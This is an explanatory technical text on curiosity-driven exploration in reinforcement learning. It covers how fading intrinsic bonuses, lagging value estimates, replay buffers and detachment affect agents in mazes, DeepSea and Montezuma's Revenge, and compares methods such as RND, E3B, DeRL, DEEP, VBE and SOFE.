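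Training the whole family takes a lot of data. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) notes that Never Give Up collects the same amount of experience with every policy, whether or not that policy contributes to learning. It also reports that training can become unstable when the two rewards differ greatly in size or frequency. In the game Surround, Never Give Up did about as well as a random agent, while R2D2, the agent it extends, achieved the best possible score.

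Agent57 has 32 policies that weight curiosity differently, and a controller chooses one for each episode, mostly based on their recent game scores. The weight on curiosity can therefore fall when exploring stops improving the score, without a fixed schedule. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the returns from the game and from curiosity. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games.

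Resetting the record is especially useful when the environment itself changes between episodes, as in a game that generates a new maze each time. A lifetime record may treat a corridor as familiar because it resembles corridors in earlier mazes, although the agent has not explored this one. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) finds that lifetime bonuses are not always appropriate in such environments. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) introduces a method for them, E3B, which extends visit counts to continuous features. Its bonus is

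i = φᵀC⁻¹φ

where φ is the list of features for the current observation, and C is a matrix that sums up the features seen so far in the episode. In the simplest case, where each state has a feature of its own and C starts as the identity matrix, successive visits pay 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This is the 1/n rule, restarted in every episode.

A bonus that keeps returning can interfere with a task reward that is already informative. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested E3B on a game with an invisible path, where stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. When the game rewarded only success, E3B raised the success rate of RetNet, a type of network with memory, from 16 to 56 per cent. The success rate of a network without memory fell from 6 per cent to zero because the network could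 not use what it found.

When the game also rewarded each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a bonus and only 61 per cent with E3B. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the drop to E3B giving a bonus at every step. RetNet succeeded 78 per cent of the time with NovelD, which gives a bonus only when novelty rises and only on the first visit to a state in each episode.

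### Bonuses that grow back

A bonus can also recover with time. In Dyna-Q+, which Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced in 1990, the bonus for taking an action in a given state is

i = κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action there, and κ is a small constant. After 100 steps the bonus is 10κ, and after 10,000 it is 100κ. The reasoning is that if the world can change, old knowledge becomes less reliable.

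Sutton tested this by altering small mazes while agents were learning them. In one experiment, agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long route to the goal before a shortcut opened. The long route stayed open, and only the agent with the growing bonus found the shortcut. In another experiment, a short route closed and a longer one opened. An otherwise identical agent without the bonus also found the new route, because its old one had stopped working. The bonus is most useful when the old route still works, because the agent's reward then doesn't indicate that a better route exists.

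The drawback is that the agent keeps retesting actions it knows to be poor. Before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the version without the bonus, and Sutton notes that it will eventually do worse than that version in a maze that never changes. Dyna-Q+ also has to track how long ago it last tried each action in each state. This is easy in a small maze but, like counting visits, it stops working when the states are screen images.

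In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) make the bonus recover in response to evidence of change instead of elapsed time. Their agent repeatedly chooses which of several quantities to sample, each with its own predictor. Some quantities are easy to predict, some are mostly noise, and some drift. They compared 14 intrinsic rewards and found that a simple reward for the amount of learning, such as the change in a predictor's weights, worked well as long as each predictor adjusted its own learning rate. When a quantity is mostly noise, its predictor lowers its learning rate, so the weights stop changing and the reward fades. If a quantity starts to drift, its predictor can make progress again and the reward returns. The test has only one state, so the agent never has to navigate back to an earlier one.

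### Signs of a badly set rate

Many designers also lower β by hand during training, but there is no standard schedule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work on the main kinds of bonus does not fully address how the balance between the bonus and the task reward should change. Designers have to judge how fast to lower β from the agent's behaviour and from the raw bonus, which they should record before any normalisation.

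If the bonus fades too fast, it is already low when the agent first enters a new place, or it reaches zero while much of the map is still unexplored. The agent may enter a new room a few times and then stop going there. Never Give Up (Badia et al.) points out that exploration becomes undirected once the novelty signal has gone. One check is to run the predictor on screens from later in the game, recorded from a human player. If its error on them is as low as in the starting room, it has generalised too far.

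If the bonus fades too slowly, familiar places still give much of the reward that new ones do, and the score stalls until the designer reduces β, the weight on the bonus. In two studies of language models, *CDE* (2025) and *ICPO* (2025), every schedule that lowered this weight during training gave better results than a constant weight.

Some bonuses level off above zero, however often the agent returns. Burda and colleagues saw this form of the noisy-TV problem in Montezuma's Revenge, with an agent that earned its bonus from errors in predicting the next observation. The game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while RND averaged 8,152.

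RND agents similarly kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges once they had collected all the rewards they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. To tell a bonus that fades slowly for this reason from one that never fades, a designer can keep training the predictor on data from the same spot. The error will keep falling if the cause is a lack of data and level off if it is noise.

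## Training a policy on a reward that keeps changing

Even a bonus that fades at a sensible rate is hard to learn from, because the agent estimates value from past rewards, and the bonus has shrunk by the time the estimates reflect it.

### How far the estimates lag

Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit and no other reward. After each visit, the agent moves its estimate of the bonus a tenth of the way towards the amount it just received. The estimate can start at 1, the bonus for the first visit, or at 0, which is closer to what an untrained network outputs.

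| Visits | Latest bonus | Estimate, starting at 1 | Estimate, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the estimate starts at 1, it is about 0.64 after ten visits, twice the latest bonus of 0.32. If a second room always gives a reward of 0.5, the agent should switch to it after four visits to the first room, since the fifth bonus is only 0.45. But its estimate for the first room stays above 0.5 until the fifteenth visit, so it makes eleven visits too many.

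Estimates for places further from the reward take longer to reflect changes in it. Suppose the agent reaches the first room through a corridor with no reward, and each trip moves the corridor's estimate a tenth of the way towards the room's. If both estimates start at 1 and there is no discounting, the corridor's is still 0.89 after ten trips. The agent relies on this more outdated estimate when it decides, at the corridor's entrance, whether to make the trip.

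A larger learning step shortens the delay. If an agent moves its estimate halfway to the latest reward on each visit, the estimate falls to 0.34 after ten visits. However, a larger step also makes the estimate noisier. If the reward varies randomly from visit to visit, the halfway rule passes on about 58 per cent of the noise's standard deviation to the estimate, compared with 23 per cent for the one-tenth rule.

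When the estimate starts at 0, the agent undervalues the room at first. The estimate peaks at about 0.30 on the eleventh visit, although the first visit gave a reward of 1, and from the twelfth visit on it is too high. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus on the reward raises the value of an action only after the agent has tried it, so the bonus can encourage the agent to repeat an action but not to try it for the first time.

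### Old bonuses in the replay buffer

Many agents train repeatedly on experience from a replay buffer, which reduces the data they need but adds another delay. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that such agents usually compute the bonus when they collect an experience and store the two together. The buffer then contains bonuses from many stages of training, and the agent learns to maximise a mixture of them.

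Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, and the buffer holds all 100 visits so far. The stored bonuses average 0.186, while the latest is 0.1. The agent's estimate of the bonus will settle near 0.19, however long it trains on this buffer. For large n, the average is about twice the latest bonus. This mostly preserves the ranking of rooms by novelty, but it gives curiosity about twice the intended weight relative to the score.

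With a neural predictor, old bonuses can also make the ranking wrong. An agent may have entered a room once, early on, and stored a bonus of 1. If the predictor has since learned from similar rooms, the current bonus might be 0.04, but the buffer still contains the 1.

Only the bonus in the stored experience goes out of date, since the game's rules have not changed. Whitney and colleagues' method, DEEP, therefore recalculates the bonus from current counts whenever it draws an experience for training. Its value estimates still lag behind the changing bonus, so DEEP also trains its exploring policy with a larger learning rate and more updates per step than usual. In a 40 × 40 grid with no task reward, an ordinary agent trained on the bonus covered the grid much faster than random movement did, and adding DEEP's faster updates made it faster still. Whitney and colleagues observed that an agent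 that updates its policy only between episodes may find the most novel state and then stay there for the rest of the episode.

On-policy algorithms avoid the buffer problem by training only on data from the current policy or a very recent one. RND uses one such algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). But Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Space-Sampled Value Decay* that old rewards also leave traces in a network's weights. In their method, the agent picks random states at each training step and moves their values slightly towards a baseline, so that states it no longer visits gradually lose their old values. A neutral baseline removes outdated optimism, while a very high one makes neglected states attractive again.

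Störck and colleagues added the forgetting rule to two algorithms, and it improved both in all six environments whose physics or rewards changed over time. They tested it for exploration only briefly, on three tasks that did not change. The method also requires a way to generate plausible states at random, which is difficult when states are screen images.

### Planning afresh at every step

An agent with a model of its environment can compute new values from current novelty instead of adjusting old ones. In the room example, after ten visits it would look up the count and plan with a next bonus of 0.30 rather than the old estimate of 0.64.

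Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, use the term over-commitment for the time agents lose unlearning bonuses that have worn off. Their agent, MAX, trains several forward models on different parts of its experience and measures novelty by how much their predictions disagree. At each step it uses these models to plan a new exploration policy from its current position. The measure of novelty stays fixed within each plan, so the planner has an unchanging reward to maximize. The agent then acts, retrains its models and plans again.

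Shyam and colleagues tested MAX on a chain of 50 states, about half of which swap the effects of "left" and "right". MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two agents without planning, one of which used a count bonus, had tried 40 per cent of them after 60 episodes. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of replanning, because the other two agents were also trying to earn the task's reward and had no model.

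A maze experiment with a simulated four-legged robot gives a fairer comparison, because one of the alternatives used the same kind of novelty measure as MAX but learned its policy from past experience. MAX reached the far end of the U-shaped maze in 40 episodes, and by then the agents without planning were only about halfway. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) similarly explains that a planner can estimate how novel a state is before visiting it, while an agent that learns only from its buffer finds out afterwards.

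Replanning takes a lot of computation, and in practice Shyam and colleagues suggest retraining the models and the policy at fixed intervals. Replanning also requires models that are accurate enough to plan with. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the models would have to predict many steps ahead in rooms the agent has barely seen.

### What the policy cannot see

Learning faster does not help if the policy lacks the information it needs to choose well. Standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume that the reward for a given state and action stays fixed. As Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, explain, a curiosity bonus also depends on a changing quantity φₜ, such as the visit counts at time t:

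i = B(s, a, s′; φₜ)

If the agent sees s but not φₜ, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, even the best policy that uses only the current observation may do worse than one that also uses the past.

Their example is a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. Suppose there is only one state, "left" gives a reward of 1 only on odd steps, and "right" gives a reward of 1 only on even steps. A policy whose only input is the state averages 1/2 per step, whatever probabilities it uses. A policy whose input also includes whether the step is odd or even can get 1 on every step.

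The same thing happens with novelty. Suppose a hall leads to ten rooms, each of which gives a bonus of 1 only on the first visit in an episode, and the agent has time for ten trips. A policy whose input includes a record of the rooms visited can earn 10. A policy whose input is only the view of the hall must use the same probabilities on every trip. It earns 1 if it always picks the same door, and about 6.5 on average if it picks uniformly at random, which is the best it can do.

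The problem is less severe if the bonus depends on counts from all of training. Those counts change slowly, so each update can move the policy towards rooms that have become relatively novel, even if the policy has no memory. If the counts restart in every episode, as in E3B, the bonus changes too fast for training to follow, and the policy needs a memory or some other access to the counts.

The invisible-path experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues gives some support for this, since E3B helped RetNet and harmed a network without memory. Among the other networks with memory, E3B raised the success rate of GatedDeltaNet from 17 to 63 per cent and that of Mamba-2 from 20 to 34 per cent. But it added only 3 or 4 percentage points for two older designs, LSTM and GRU, so having some form of memory is not enough for a large gain. The experiment also can't show whether the better networks used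 their memory to track the bonus, because the task itself requires remembering the path.

### Separate value estimates in RND

Since the score and the bonus behave so differently, Burda and colleagues gave their RND agent a separate value estimate for each. The return is a sum of rewards, so it splits into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. Two outputs of the same network, called value heads, can learn the two parts separately, and the agent adds them:

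V = V_E + V_I

Burda and colleagues expected that estimating V_E and V_I separately would in itself help, because V_E has a fixed target and only V_I has to follow a moving one. They tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with both returns ending at "game over", and a single value estimate did slightly better than two.

However, two heads allow the returns to follow different rules. Burda and colleagues argue that the intrinsic return should continue past the end of an episode. They compare the agent to someone who tries a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. A player who fails only has to replay the opening of the game, but if the return stops at "game over", a failed jump removes any return from later discoveries, which makes the agent too cautious. Continuing the score's return in the same way would be risky, because an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately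 lose, and repeat this forever.

Agents trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms and scored higher when the intrinsic return continued across episodes. When Burda and colleagues added the game score to the reward, agents with continuing intrinsic returns still found more rooms, but their average score was about the same as with episodic returns. Rewarding the score probably already preserved much of the useful behaviour.

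They also tested different discount factors for the score and the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 61 per cent with 0.999. Raising the factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the factor for the bonus as well made performance worse.

One possible explanation is that a distant bonus often fades before its value has spread back along the route. Yet agents trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one of them reached 21. The evidence is also noisy. The discount test averaged five runs, and Burda and colleagues got very different results when they repeated the best setting with ten new runs.

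"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes a weakness that may also come from looking only a short way ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to leave two of the easier doors closed and save the keys for the last two. RND agents rarely discovered this strategy. Opening a door brings an immediate reward, while the bonus for saving a key comes much later.

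### Exploration as its own objective

RND still trains one policy on the sum of both rewards. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, instead treat exploration as a second objective and combine the two only when the agent chooses an action. The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for the task and a value U(s, a) for exploration, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κU(s, a)

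Suppose one door has Q = 0.2 and U = 0.8, and another has Q = 0.5 and U = 0.1. With κ = 1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so the agent takes the first door. If the designer sets κ to 0, the agent immediately takes the second. An agent with a single estimate for the combined reward would need more training before it switched, because its estimate would still contain past bonuses. Morere and Ramos report that such agents tend to explore too much and can get stuck moving between neighbouring states. Keeping U separate protects Q from old bonuses, but U must still be learned from a reward that changes.

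Wahab and colleagues avoid that problem by adding a bonus to the value directly, without learning it from bonuses on the reward. Their method, VBE, starts with a random network f that assigns a value to every action in every state and never changes. It then works backwards to a reward that would produce those values:

r_f = f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the task policy would take next. If f gives the current action a value of 2 and the next one a value of 1, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Adding the discounted future value of 0.9 gives 2 again. A second network learns the values that follow from this reward, and its remaining error, |f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)|, is the exploration bonus. With several such pairs, the agent uses the largest error.

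The error is usually large for actions the agent has never tried, so the agent has a reason to try them. Once the second network has learned f, the bonus is zero. Wahab and colleagues have no proof that the bonus always reaches zero while the policy is changing, but it did in all their experiments.

They tested the method on DeepSea, a grid of N × N cells in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at a time, going left or right. In the usual version, the agent receives a small penalty for going right, and the only large reward is at the bottom right. Reaching it takes N correct choices in a row, so random actions succeed about once in 1,000 episodes when N = 10 and once in a billion when N = 30.

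Wahab and colleagues removed the task reward and counted how many cells each agent visited. With N = 50, all the agents soon reached about 300 of the 1,275 reachable cells. After that, the agent using RND with a separate value estimate found new cells only slowly. VBE visited every cell, even with a single random network. But each cell in this test had its own input, so the agents could not generalise from one to another. On six Atari games, with three runs each, VBE did about as well as RND overall, and none of the agents did well in Private Eye.

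### One policy to explore and another to score

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train two policies with a method called DeRL. The exploring policy collects all the data and learns from the score plus the bonus. The exploiting policy trains on the same data but is rewarded only for the score, so its reward doesn't change.

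DEEP also has two policies, but it trains the exploring one on the bonus alone. It chooses actions by multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the task policy gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the exploring policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the agent goes right about 79 per cent of the time. In a grid with a known goal, DEEP's task policy learned the way as fast as an agent without a bonus, even though DEEP explored more than the ordinary bonus agent.

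Schäfer and colleagues varied the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 100 and how quickly the bonus faded. Agents with a single policy often learned little or nothing at unsuitable settings, while DeRL agents were generally less sensitive to these settings. On some tasks, DeRL's exploiting policy needed up to 40 per cent fewer interactions with the environment to reach a high score.

The two policies can also come to favor different actions, which leaves the exploiting policy with little data on the actions it prefers. Some versions of DeRL correct for this by weighting each action by the exploiting policy's probability of taking it divided by the exploring policy's. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the action gets a weight of 90. Schäfer and colleagues found that unstable weights coincided with some of the drops in performance. Penalizing differences between the two policies made training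 steadier, but it also restricts exploration.

DeRL's benefit depends on the task. In Hallway, a corridor, the agent scores by staying at a goal and gains nothing by exploring further. With the goal 30 cells away at the far end, count-based DeRL averaged 0.55, while a single policy trained with the same algorithm and a count bonus averaged −0.33. But a single policy with the ICM bonus averaged 1.16 there. In DeepSea, where the explorer takes much the same route as an agent seeking the reward, a single policy often did better than DeRL.

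*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploring policies, each with a different bonus. Each explorer has one value estimate for its bonus and another for the task reward. The method calculates the gradient that would increase each explorer's task reward and passes these gradients back to a base policy, which therefore trains only for the task. If the bonuses fade with experience, though, the explorers still have to learn from a changing reward, as in DeRL.

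### Giving the policy the counts

SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration), a method by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, keeps a single policy and adds the missing information, φₜ, to its input. With a count bonus, the agent receives its observation together with a map of how often it has visited each place, and a small additional network processes the map. The bonus is then a fixed function of the policy's input.

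Creus Castanyer and colleagues first tested SOFE without a task reward in three 32 × 32 mazes. With the same bonus, agents generally covered more of the maze when they could see their visit counts. SOFE also improved coverage in a large 3-D world with lava, water and jump pads, where the researchers divided the map into 24 × 24 squares to count visits.

They then placed a goal in one of the mazes, 75 coordinated actions away. Agents without a bonus never reached it during training. PPO and A2C, another on-policy algorithm, came close to the best possible score only with SOFE. PPO with an LSTM, a network with memory, also needed SOFE to come close, although it could in principle have learned to keep count by itself.

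The results on DeepSea are less clear. The table gives average scores for different grid sizes N, where the maximum score is 0.99. The scores for the plain count bonus and DeRL come from Schäfer and colleagues, and those for SOFE come from Creus Castanyer and colleagues. DQN learns action values from a replay buffer.

| Algorithm and method | N = 10 | N = 14 | N = 20 | N = 24 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
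| A2C, plain count bonus | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| A2C, DeRL | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A2C, SOFE | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PPO, plain count bonus | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| PPO, DeRL | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| PPO, SOFE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DQN, DeRL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| DQN, SOFE | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

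Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better than DeRL on the harder versions. This is true with DQN, where SOFE leads on the three largest grids. But if we compare the methods algorithm by algorithm, DeRL has the higher average in 8 of the 15 cases, including N = 14 with all three algorithms, N = 20 with A2C and N = 24 with PPO. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation in the results, and DeRL with PPO fails at N = 20 but does well at N = 24, which suggests that the results depend heavily on luck.

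A more serious problem for the argument is that the plain count bonus has a higher average score than SOFE in nine of the ten cases with A2C or PPO, even though the policy can't see the counts. The two studies used different code and settings, so this doesn't prove that SOFE makes learning worse. But the DeepSea results provide no good evidence that hiding the counts held these agents back. For DQN, where SOFE did best, neither study gives a score for a plain count bonus.

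The last tests used E3B. SOFE gives its policy either the full matrix C of the episode's features or only the diagonal. E3B can solve the MiniHack task, finding a goal in a new six-room map each time, without SOFE. Procgen-Maze is harder because both the images and the layout change between episodes, and E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE. The policies in both tests already had an LSTM. SOFE also improved E3B's coverage of 100 photorealistic apartments that the agents had not seen in training.

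### How stationary is the result?

With visit counts, SOFE makes the reward stationary, because the counts determine the bonus and the agent can update them after each step from the new state alone. But if the counts cover all of training, they never go down, so the agent never sees exactly the same input twice. It can benefit from the fixed reward only if its network generalises from one count map to another. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect networks to be better at this than at following a changing reward.

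They also tested how agents use the map by giving them false counts that marked every place but one as visited. The agents went straight to the remaining place. This suggests that SOFE might also help because a map of unexplored places is useful for choosing where to go, even if the changing reward wasn't causing trouble. Showing the map to agents whose bonus doesn't depend on the counts could separate the two explanations.

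RND is much harder to make stationary. Its φₜ includes every weight of the predictor P. In a standard Atari network, the connections from the image-processing layers to the 512 outputs alone have about 1.6 million weights, compared with 1,024 counts for a 32 × 32 maze. Even knowing all the weights would not be enough to work out how the bonus will change, because that also depends on the next training batch, the optimiser's internal state and the running averages RND uses for normalisation.

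For E3B, the full matrix C is 512 × 512, or 262,144 numbers, which the researchers could still process with an image network. But the features come from an encoder that is also being trained. Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to such auxiliary models also make a bonus nonstationary, although elsewhere they treat C as the only part of E3B's bonus that changes.

For example, suppose the encoder represents the kitchen as (1, 0) and the cellar as (0, 1), and C starts as the identity matrix. After 100 visits to the kitchen, the diagonal of C is (101, 1), and the policy learns to respond to this by going to the cellar. If further training swaps the two features, 100 visits to the kitchen in a later episode give (1, 101). The policy now responds by going to the kitchen, even though the bonus there is still 1/101. A short learned summary of the predictor's weights or of the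 matrix would have the same problem, because its meaning could change during training.

A fixed reward can still lead to poor exploration. Viteri and colleagues study an alarm environment in which policies can base each action on the full history, including every count. The reward is the surprise of each observation, measured as −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. They prove that with this reward, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the best policies are exactly those that never ask whether the alarm will ring. The random display teaches the agent nothing, but each new digit is still surprising and so earns a reward.

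## Detachment: how an agent loses track of a place worth exploring

A fading bonus can lead an agent to abandon a promising area before exploring it thoroughly, and never go back. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment, and define it as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. An area is interesting if there is evidence, such as a low visit count, that it could lead somewhere new. The frontier is the set of known states from which the agent could have gone on to unexplored ones.

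Agents that train only on the task's reward detach almost inevitably, because nothing draws them to a frontier unless the reward lies in that direction. Curiosity bonuses are supposed to prevent detachment, but the way they fade can also cause it.

### The two mazes

*Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) explains detachment with an imagined agent that starts every episode between the entrances to two mazes. By chance it goes west first. Each new stretch of the west maze gives a bonus, so the policy learns to go further in, until it has explored half the maze. By then, the bonuses along that half have faded.

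The agent still takes some random actions, which eventually lead it into the east maze, where even the first few steps give a full bonus. Training reinforces those steps, and the agent keeps going east until it has explored the whole maze and used up the bonuses there as well.

The best place left to explore is now the frontier halfway through the west maze, but the agent keeps no list of frontiers. It stored the route only in its networks' weights, and the long training in the east has probably overwritten it through catastrophic forgetting. The bonuses can't lead the agent there as they did the first time, because the first half of the west maze no longer gives any. If everything near its usual paths is familiar too, exploration stalls, even though the second half of the west maze still offers bonuses.

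The agent had good reason to go east, since the nearest bonuses were there. Its mistake is that it doesn't return west once the east maze has no bonuses left.

### Ten moves from the start

Suppose the western frontier is ten moves from the start. Each move offers four actions, only one of which is right, and any error ends the episode. An agent that acts at random gets all ten moves right with a probability of

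1/4¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about once in 1.05 million tries.

The agent did far better the first time because every cell along the way gave a bonus. Finding the first correct move takes four tries on average. The bonus teaches the policy to repeat that move, and finding the second takes about four more. If the agent learns each move perfectly from a single success, it reaches the frontier in about 40 episodes. A real network needs more practice, but the number of tries still grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially.

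Suppose the bonuses on these ten moves have faded to zero, while any step beyond the frontier gives a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that bonus is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, from the start. Once the east maze is worth less than this, an agent that remembers the western route will go back west.

| | Agent remembers the route | Agent has forgotten the route |
|---|---|---|
| Trail still gives bonuses | Returns easily | Relearns the route in about 40 episodes |
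| Trail gives no more bonuses | Returns for a bonus worth about 0.90 | Gets back about once in 1.05 million tries |

Detachment therefore occurs only when the agent has used up the intrinsic reward along the path to a place and has also forgotten how to return there. Aubret and colleagues similarly describe it as a distant intrinsic reward combined with catastrophic forgetting.

The agent has to remember what the frontier is worth as well as how to get there. If its value estimate for going west has dropped to zero, it has no reason to use a route it still knows. The estimate also can't include a bonus the agent has never received, unless its network generalises from similar places. The figure of 0.90 therefore assumes the agent has already been a step or two past the frontier.

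Even partial forgetting can cut the agent off from the frontier. On a ten-move route, a policy that picks the right action 90 per cent of the time at each move reaches the frontier on about 35 per cent of tries. At 70 per cent per move this falls to 2.8 per cent, and at 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Short routes are much safer. With four actions to choose from, random moves would reach a frontier three moves away about once in 64 tries.

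### Restoring the bonuses

One possible remedy is to let the bonuses grow back, as Sutton's Dyna-Q+ does for actions the agent hasn't tried recently. In the example, this would let the agent relearn the western route in about 40 episodes. But Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem, because the process could repeat indefinitely. The agent might use up the restored bonuses in the west, wander east, where the bonuses have also recovered, and forget the western route again.

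Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, argue that this kind of cycle can arise even when the bonuses never recover. In their example, an agent gets a bonus of 1/N, where N is the visit count, and several corridors lead from one starting point. Suppose the agent has visited every cell in one long corridor 1,000 times, so that each gives a bonus of 0.001. It moves to a second long corridor and stays until each cell there has 1,500 visits and gives only 0.00067. The agent then returns to the first corridor because its bonuses are now higher. Every cell in a third corridor would give a bonus of 1, but after so much training the policy only leads the agent into the first two.

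Something similar happened in a test with seven rooms in a row. The area with high RND bonuses kept shifting back and forth between neighbouring rooms, and after about 10 million steps the RND agent was still stuck in the fifth room.

Restored bonuses help more if the agent gets further each time it returns. If each return independently has a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent past the old frontier, its chance of getting past within ten returns is about 89 per cent. But if the next obstacle is so hard that the agent always uses up the restored bonuses before passing it, more returns will achieve little.

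Restoring the bonuses often enough could also stop the agent from forgetting the route. Never Give Up restores much of the bonus at the start of every episode, so the agent keeps receiving rewards along old routes and keeps practising them. This may partly explain its success in Pitfall, although a high score doesn't show that the agent would have detached without the restored bonuses.

A bonus can also return by accident when RND's predictor forgets old states. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) treats this as a fault and corrects it by also training the predictor on stored examples. This keeps the agent from wasting time in familiar places. But if the policy has forgotten the way to a frontier, the correction also removes bonuses that might have led it back.

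### Keeping old experience

The other approach is to preserve the agent's memory of the route. An agent with a replay buffer can keep training on its old trips through the west maze while it explores the east. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that this could prevent detachment in theory, but they argue that the buffer would have to be very large to keep the old trips until the agent needed them, and that large buffers can make training unstable.

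If a buffer holds only the latest million steps, it contains nothing from the west after the agent spends a million steps in the east. An agent that needs 100 million steps to finish the east maze would need a buffer a hundred times larger to keep its data from the west. With one 84 × 84 grayscale image per step and one byte per pixel, that buffer would take about 700 gigabytes without compression.

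Even then, the agent might rarely train on the western route. If 100,000 of the 100 million stored steps (0.1 per cent) come from the west, an agent training on random batches of 32 sees a western step about once every 31 batches.

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that prioritised replay can make forgetting worse. Prioritised replay draws more often on experience where the value estimate is badly wrong, so in principle it should return to the western route as soon as the network starts to forget it. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, an agent with prioritised replay trained at first almost entirely on the opening stage, then on a mixture of stages, and later almost entirely on the last one it had reached. With more training, it moved back and forth between stages instead of mixing them steadily, which would protect the network against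 forgetting. Drawing at random from the buffer doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that spends a long time at one frontier fills the buffer with experience from there.

A replay buffer is a reasonable defence against detachment if the agent doesn't stay away too long. It also preserves the information needed to estimate the frontier's value, provided the agent recalculates old bonuses before training on them. A designer could reserve part of the buffer for rare places, which would take far less storage than keeping everything. Go-Explore goes further and keeps an archive of places and ways to reach them.

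### Four corridors

Both papers by Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment as a hypothesis, and the two-maze case is a thought experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested a related case with four separate corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells long, that all began at the same place. There was no task reward. They compared a count bonus, RND and their own method, BeBold. Like NovelD, BeBold gives a bonus only when novelty rises and only on the first visit to a state in each episode. In its basic form, the bonus is

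i = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

A step between two cells visited 1,000 times each gives no reward, while a step from one of them to a cell visited once gives a reward of 0.999.

For this test, Zhang and colleagues removed the lower limit of zero. The bonuses along a corridor then add up to 1/N at its end minus 1/N at its start, because the terms in between cancel. The total can't exceed 1 however long the corridor is, so the agent has no reason to prefer the longest one.

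The table gives the average number of visits to each corridor over four runs. The last column measures how evenly the visits are spread, from 0 if they are all in one corridor to 2 if every corridor has the same number.

| Bonus | 40 cells | 10 cells | 30 cells | 10 cells | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 | 1.06 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 | 0.24 |
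| BeBold with visit counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 | 1.97 |

The RND agents almost completely neglected the two long corridors. The preferred corridor varied between runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights of the network that estimates values.

The results show that curious agents can neglect whole areas and that changing the bonus can largely prevent it, but not why the agents neglected those areas. We can't tell from total visits whether an agent explored half of a corridor and then lost the way back, as in the two-maze case, or hardly entered the corridor at all.

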